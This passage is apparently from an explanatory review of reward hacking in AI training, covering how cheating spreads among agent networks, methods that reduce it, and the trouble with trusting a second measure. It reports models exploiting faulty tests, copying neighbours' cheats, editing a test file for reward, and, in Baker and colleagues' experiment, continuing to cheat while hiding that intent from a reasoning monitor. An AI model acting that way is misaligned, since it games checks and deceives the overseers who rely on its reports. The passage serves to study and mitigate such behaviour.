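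Vaid also planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

As with the Indonesian schools that still used paper, this kind of spread biases any comparison with an untreated group. Suppose 100 agents receive a new tool and 50 of them cheat as a result, while another 100 work without the tool but can read the first group's code. Only 5 in each group would have cheated if the tool did not exist, but 35 in the second group now cheat by copying what they see. The difference between the groups is 15 percentage points, even though the tool raised cheating by 45 points in the first group and 30 in the second. To measure the whole effect, the evaluator has to keep the groups' work separate or compare whole teams that have the tool with whole teams that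 do not.

The rates are not estimates for ordinary work, because every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating did not always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent against 32), but in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

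### Narrowing the gap

Helff and colleagues closed the gap with a better verifier, and Moya and colleagues nearly closed it by auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs. Another approach is to limit how far training can go. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a model for moving away from its starting policy worked much like stopping early. At any given distance from that policy, the reference score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early helps only if the developer has a second measure to determine when to stop.

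Correcting one known bias may not be enough. Models trained directly on people's preferences often learn to write longer answers, but the 2024 study of these methods found that correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a method that screens each new experience before the agent learns from it. In one test game, diamonds are worth 1 point and rocks are worth -1, but a switch makes the rocks appear to be worth 10. When the agent receives a surprising reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both policies using the agent's existing estimates of value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven small simulated environments, agents trained this way performed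 about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial data without any reward hacking, which may be hard to get for a language model that already hacks its reward.

Human demonstrations can also help. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes an arithmetic puzzle in which a model could earn the reward by editing the file that tested its answer. Adding a second reward, learned from human demonstrations, raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the true reward, with very little cheating, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Imitating the demonstrations without the test reward also produced little cheating but hardly improved accuracy.

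### How far to trust the second standard

The gap between the proxy and reference scores understates the proxy's error if the reference score has some of the same errors. Suppose training raises the proxy score by 12 points and the reference score by 8, but 6 of those 8 points arise because both models overrate long answers. The true gain is then 2 points, so the proxy overstates it by 10, although the gap between the scores is only 4. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models' errors may be correlated and that their reference model may differ from what people want.

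*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) removes this doubt by using tasks for which a program can calculate the true reward of every output exactly. It compares models trained on seven faulty verifiers, each built with a single flaw, with a control trained on the exact reward. With one lenient verifier, the model ended up with less true reward than the control in every repetition, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. A second lenient verifier reduced the true reward even more.

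Experiments with an exact second standard often use deliberately weakened verifiers or tasks with a known loophole, so they cannot show how often training exploits a flaw in practice. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which is closer to ordinary practice, compares several verifiers for training on mathematics problems, using GPT-4o to judge 1,000 sampled answers at each stage. With a verifier specially trained for the job, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgment after about 450 rounds, and performance as judged by GPT-4o later fell steeply. The reward and GPT-4o's judgment stayed close with a simple rule-based verifier and with a version of the same model without that training. GPT-4o could be making some of the same mistakes as the verifiers, so its agreement with the reward is weaker evidence than its disagreement.

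Repairing a verifier changes what the next round of training can exploit. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final reference score by β*d* × log *k*. With β at 0.25 and *d* at 2, four rounds would add about 0.7. But the calculation assumes that each new proxy is as hard to exploit as the last. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that models and their evaluators often adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots, so fixed tests and one-off repairs are not enough.

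In the train problems, the stricter check would no longer be an independent standard once it supplied the reward. A model could still pass it by describing each eastbound train separately, such as the one with a red car and two short ones, or the one with a blue roof. The output would still be a list of trains, with descriptions in place of names, and both checks would accept it.

Vaid cites an experiment in which this kind of adaptation did occur. Baker and colleagues (2025) used a training reward that included a monitor, which checked the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed any intention to cheat.
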